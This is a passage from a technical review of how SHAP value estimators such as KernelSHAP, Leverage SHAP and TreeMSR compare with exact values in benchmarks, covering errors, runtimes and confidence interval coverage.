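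## Experiments that compare estimates and intervals with exact values

To measure an estimator's error, researchers need exact SHAP values, which are hardest to compute where estimators are most needed. They therefore test on problems where they can compute exact values. Some use tree models, for which TreeSHAP computes exact values with any number of features. Others use models with so few features that they can evaluate every coalition. *Verified SHAP* warns that results from such tests may not generalise to real-world neural networks.

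Results on tree models may not carry over to other models. In the benchmark by Musco and Witter, each model adds up 100 trees with a depth of at most 4. Each path to a leaf tests at most four features, so the coalition values contain no interaction among five or more features, whereas those of a neural network can. The hidden-coalition game, whose outcome depends on all players at once, therefore couldn't occur in this benchmark with more than four features.

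### Errors on tree models

Musco and Witter trained XGBoost models on eight datasets from the SHAP library. They measured the relative squared error, the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared exact values. The table shows this error's mean over 100 runs for five of the datasets, with a budget of 10 coalition values per feature. Plain KernelSHAP samples coalitions independently, while the optimized version in the SHAP library uses paired sampling and limits repeated coalitions.

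| Dataset | Plain KernelSHAP | Permutation sampling | Optimized KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.030 | 0.0013 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Adult | 0.060 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Independent | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| NHANES | 0.054 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

Squaring makes these errors look small. On Communities, the hardest dataset, the square roots of the means are 34 percent for plain KernelSHAP, 15 percent for the optimized version and 12 percent for Leverage SHAP. These percentages measure error over the whole list of SHAP values, so the relative error of a small individual value can be much larger.

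Most of the improvement over plain KernelSHAP comes from paired sampling. On Communities, adding paired sampling to plain KernelSHAP lowers its mean error from 0.118 to 0.026, and removing it from Leverage SHAP raises the error from 0.014 to 0.067. Across experiments with different budgets, pairing reduces the squared error by a factor of roughly four or more.

Musco and Witter report that Leverage SHAP halves the error of optimized KernelSHAP on average. That average covers budgets from 5 to 160 coalition values per feature and excludes cases where both methods evaluate every coalition. It depends heavily on three datasets with 8 to 12 features, where Leverage SHAP's squared error averages only 25 percent of KernelSHAP's. The improvement is consistent but smaller on the four datasets with more features, where the squared error averages about 65 percent of KernelSHAP's, which corresponds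 to a reduction of about 20 percent in the unsquared error.

The errors also vary widely between runs. On Adult, Leverage SHAP's median error is 0.001, a quarter of its mean, because a minority of runs have much larger errors. The runs explain different inputs, so the variation reflects both random sampling and differences in how difficult the inputs are. A user who explains one unusual input can't tell from the mean how large the error will be.

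### Interactions and noisy coalition values

The errors of KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP grow with $\gamma$, which measures how poorly an additive function fits the coalition values. In the artificial games that Musco and Witter used to test this, Leverage SHAP had the lower median error with 10 and 14 players, but optimized KernelSHAP came close to it with 12 and 16. The ranking of two estimators on nearly additive models therefore may or may not hold on models with strong interactions.

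In a second experiment, they added random noise to each coalition value. This noise arises in interventional SHAP when the user estimates each coalition's average from a fresh sample of background rows. For a yes/no classifier, a sample of 100 rows gives noise with a standard deviation of at most 0.05. Using the same 100 rows for all coalitions avoids this noise.

At noise levels up to 0.1, with 10 coalition values per feature, Leverage SHAP was the most accurate of the three main methods on every dataset where sampling was needed. At levels of 0.5 and 1, most of the error came from the noise, and optimized KernelSHAP was slightly more accurate in some cases on California, Adult and NHANES. The noise is in the units of the model's output, so a level of 0.1 is large for a probability but negligible for a price in dollars. On the Iris dataset, which has only 16 coalitions, the methods that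 evaluated all of them had errors only because of the noise.

### Estimators with a substitute function

Witter and colleagues tested their regression-adjusted method, which computes the SHAP values of a substitute function and corrects them by sampling. For datasets with fewer than 30 features, they used neural networks and computed exact values by evaluating every coalition. For larger datasets, they used random forests and an exact algorithm for trees. The table gives mean relative squared errors in millionths, with 40 coalition values per feature. TreeMSR is the version that uses boosted trees as the substitute.

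| Dataset | Model explained | Permutation sampling | KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP | TreeMSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | neural network | 4,260 | 1,570 | 543 | 17 |
| Bike sharing | neural network | 5,870 | 2,810 | 1,910 | 620 |
| Breast cancer | random forest | 1,070 | 2,300 | 973 | 314 |
| Independent | random forest | 274 | 150 | 79 | 71 |
| NHANES | random forest | 27 | 13 | 9 | 0.03 |
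| Communities | random forest | 103 | 92 | 65 | 26 |
| Mean of all eight datasets | both | 1,480 | 876 | 457 | 135 |

Leverage SHAP's mean error, in the last row, is 3.4 times TreeMSR's. The ratio varies widely between datasets, from about 280 on NHANES to 1.1 on Independent, and TreeMSR does slightly worse than Leverage SHAP on a dataset of real estate prices. The bike-sharing data contribute about half of Leverage SHAP's mean error.

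The random forests also favour TreeMSR, because boosted trees can approximate a forest more easily than they can approximate many other models. The Adult result shows that TreeMSR can also work very well for a neural network, but that network has only 12 features. TreeMSR also needs enough data to fit its trees. Witter and colleagues report that it generally does worse than KernelSHAP at low budgets and better than Leverage SHAP at larger ones. Proxy SPEX, a rival method that also fits boosted trees but omits the correction, does better than KernelSHAP with up to about 5 coalition values per feature and worse at moderate and larger budgets.

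The correction is most accurate when each substitute is fitted and corrected on different samples. Witter and colleagues compared this with using all samples for both steps, in 112 combinations of a dataset and a set of Shapley-like weights. With trees as substitutes, separate samples gave the lower error in 90 combinations, and using the same samples typically made the error 1.8 times larger. Using separate samples also took 2.6 to 9.9 times as long. With an additive substitute, the two methods were nearly equally accurate.

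The two benchmarks share some datasets, including Communities. Leverage SHAP's mean error on it is 0.014 in the first benchmark and 0.000065 in the second, about 215 times lower. The second benchmark has four times the budget, but that would normally reduce the squared error only by a factor of about four. Most of the remaining difference must come from the models and the way the tests fill in missing features. The error measured on one model is therefore a poor predictor of the error on another, even if both use the same data.

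In 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that EASE, which chooses its sampling probabilities and substitute function to minimize the estimated error, has a lower mean squared error than existing estimators at the same budget. Li and colleagues reported in the same year that Adalina performs consistently well across different value functions and Shapley-like weights. They also noted that biased estimators can be much more accurate in practice than unbiased ones, although their proved bounds are usually worse. An estimator with a better proved bound therefore doesn't necessarily have a smaller typical error.

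In each of these studies, researchers tested their own new method and chose the datasets, budgets and competing methods. The results may still be correct, but the estimators would be easier to compare on a shared benchmark with fixed models and budgets.

### Neural networks with certified exact values

Boetius and colleagues used VeriSHAP's exact values to test estimators on small neural networks with up to 25 features, with the dataset mean as the reference input. Over 100 runs, Leverage SHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, as it had been on trees. LinearMSR, the regression-adjusted method with an additive substitute, was about as accurate as Leverage SHAP.

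TreeMSR's results varied much more. Its position relative to the other two methods was similar on the mushroom, obesity and automobile data but different on the German credit data. Boetius and colleagues note that this volatility did not appear in the earlier tests on tree models with many features. This difference supports the concern that a method can look better on trees than on networks.

They also included a network with 27 features, for which VeriSHAP found only bounds. There they measured the distance from each estimate to the nearer bound and called it an optimistic error. For estimates outside the bounds, this distance is never larger than the true error, but for estimates inside them it can be. For example, if the bounds are 0.10 and 0.14, and the estimate and the exact value are both 0.12, the true error is zero but the optimistic error is 0.02. Counting every estimate inside the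 bounds as having zero error would give a true lower limit.

In a separate experiment, Boetius and colleagues increased the estimators' sample sizes until each ran out of memory on a 48 GB GPU. None of the four estimators reached VeriSHAP's accuracy. The table compares the time for 100 runs at the largest sample size that fit in memory with the median time VeriSHAP took to compute the exact values once.

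| Method | Mushroom | Credit default | Automobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 100 runs | 346 s | 123 s | 351 s |
| Leverage SHAP, 100 runs | 291 s | 324 s | 314 s |
| LinearMSR, 100 runs | 267 s | 270 s | 274 s |
| TreeMSR, 100 runs | 895 s | 132 s | 341 s |
| VeriSHAP, exact values | 25 s | 133 s | 316 s |

Boetius and colleagues count 100 runs on the grounds that a single run gives no indication of the estimate's variance. This overstates the computation needed for an error bar, because a user can estimate the variance from batches within one run, as in the methods for KernelSHAP intervals. One KernelSHAP run on the mushroom data took only about 3.5 seconds. The memory limit also depends on the software. An estimator whose memory use doesn't grow with the sample, such as Adalina, can process any number of coalitions. Still, the experiment shows that these programs, as released, can't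 replace certified computation when a user needs very precise values.

### Coverage of intervals

Researchers have tested intervals much less often than point estimates, and few recent tests compare intervals with exact SHAP values. The benchmarks above measure how far estimates fall from the exact values, but not how often 95 percent intervals contain those values.

In 2020, Slack and colleagues tested whether BayesSHAP's 95 percent credible intervals, computed from 100 perturbed inputs, contained the values estimated from 10,000. They judged the intervals well calibrated. However, the reference values were estimates from the same method, so if the regression converged to a wrong value, both estimates would share the error and the test would not detect it.

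Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments measured how often a confirmed ranking was wrong, not whether each interval contained its exact value. The simulations that accompany the 2025 limit theorem for KernelSHAP are more direct evidence that the theorem's formula gives intervals of the right width, but they cover only one setting, with four features.

Some coverage rates of central-limit intervals are easy to calculate without an experiment. If a feature either switches the output from 0 to 1 or has no effect, the number of switches in a sample follows a binomial distribution. The coverage rate is then the total probability of all samples whose interval contains the exact value.

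| How often the feature switches the output | Draws | Coverage of the nominal 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 24 (feature 3 in the three-feature example) | 10 | 90 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 63 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 93 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63 percent |

Coverage depends mainly on how many switches the sample is likely to contain. Good coverage with 1,000 draws on features with frequent effects is therefore little evidence of good coverage for features with rare effects. Averaging over all features can also hide low coverage for some of them. If 90 features have 95 percent coverage and 10 have 63 percent, the average is still about 92 percent.

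For conformal intervals, the 95 percent guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so one calibrated system can have higher or lower coverage. With 999 calibration inputs, the coverage on new inputs from the same population will usually lie between about 93.6 and 96.3 percent, so a measured coverage of 94 percent would be consistent with the theory. A more informative experiment would calibrate on one population and test on another, or measure coverage separately for rejected and accepted applicants, because the guarantee doesn't apply to those cases.

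A coverage test also needs many repetitions. If an interval has 95 percent coverage, the rate observed in 100 independent runs will typically be within about 4 percentage points of 95. That many runs are enough to detect a severe failure, but not to reliably distinguish 95 percent coverage from 92. With 1,000 runs, the margin falls to about 1.4 points. VeriSHAP's exact values make tests of this size possible for small neural networks, because the slow exact computation has to run only once per input.

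### Default budgets and new models

By default, KernelSHAP in the SHAP library uses $2n+2048$ coalitions for a model with $n$ features, or all possible coalitions if there are fewer. That is about 70 coalitions per feature for 30 features. For 1,000 features, it is about 4 per feature, which is below the smallest budget that Musco and Witter tested, 5 per feature. With 30 features and 100 background rows, the default requires about 211,000 model runs.

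The library's permutation program has a default limit of 500 evaluations. With $n$ features, going through one order of the features and its reverse takes $2n+1$ evaluations. The default limit is enough for four such pairs with 60 features, and too small for even one with 250 or more.

Neither program reports a confidence interval by default. The permutation program has an option that returns a measure of spread, but the KernelSHAP program returns only the estimates. To see its sampling error, a user has to repeat the run with different random seeds or use other software. If a few runs on the same input differ widely, the budget is too small. Close agreement is weaker evidence that the budget is large enough, because all the runs may have missed the same rare effect.

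Benchmarks can help a user choose an estimator and decide how many coalition values to start with. Their results justify paired sampling and give a reason to prefer Leverage SHAP to KernelSHAP when both use the same number of coalition values. But benchmarks can't guarantee an error limit for a new model. Even for the tested model, if none of 100 randomly chosen explanations exceeds some error limit, up to about 3 percent of explanations from the same population could still exceed it, at 95 percent confidence, and that 3 percent figure doesn't apply to other models.
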